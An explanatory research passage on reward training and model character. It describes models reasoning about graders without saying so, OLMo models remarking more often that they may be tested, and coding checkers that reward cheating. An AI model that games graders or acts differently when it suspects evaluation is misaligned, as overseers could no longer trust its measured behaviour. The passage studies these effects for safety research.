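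A model can also reason about the grader without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

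The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In December 2026, vigji tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Olmo 3's developers have published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatically checked rewards. The model may have had too little of this training to show the effect, or its tasks may have rewarded thoughts about the grader less often. A model also needs some idea of its grader before it can tailor its answers to it, and Olmo 3 may have less situational awareness than o3 did. Or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs firmly enough to affect the code it wrote, a difficulty that Højmark's team also met in some of its environments.

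Another trait did increase in the same family of models. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often a model says that someone may be testing it. They cite a comparison in which OLMo-3.1-32B-Think made such remarks about twice as often as its predecessor, OLMo-3-32B-Think. The newer model had the same training data and about three more weeks of reinforcement learning with checked rewards. Bharadwaj and Kirk then used five safety benchmarks to measure the rate of these remarks at each stage of training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with training on preferences between answers, and rose again with checked rewards.

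A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't a value, and nobody set out to reward it, but it could have appeared in the rollouts. Most training problems look like exam questions, so a model might well say so. If the remark accompanied careful work, it would have been reinforced along with the correct answer. The increase could therefore be trait hitchhiking through direct updates, without any influence from one context to another.

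It also complicates every other measurement of character before and after training. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of cases when it suspects a test and in 80% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 10% of the time before training and 20% of the time afterwards, its score rises from 81.5% to 83%, although it behaves the same way in each situation. The same shift could hide a real decline. If the rate of good behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test fell from 80% to 78%, its new score would be 81.4%, and a researcher comparing that with the original 81.5% would report no change.

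These results make it risky to infer the effect of training on algebra from the effect of rewarding cheating or selfishness. The helpfulness control and the replication on Olmo 3 suggest that reward training can leave a trait roughly unchanged when the reward has little to do with it. But whether a subject is morally neutral depends partly on the checker. If the checker can't distinguish a correct solution from code that merely passes its tests, a plain coding course rewards cheating whenever the model tries it, and the course starts to resemble the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues. An algebra checker that compares only final answers gives the model fewer ways to cheat, though it still gives full reward to a lucky guess presented as a proof.
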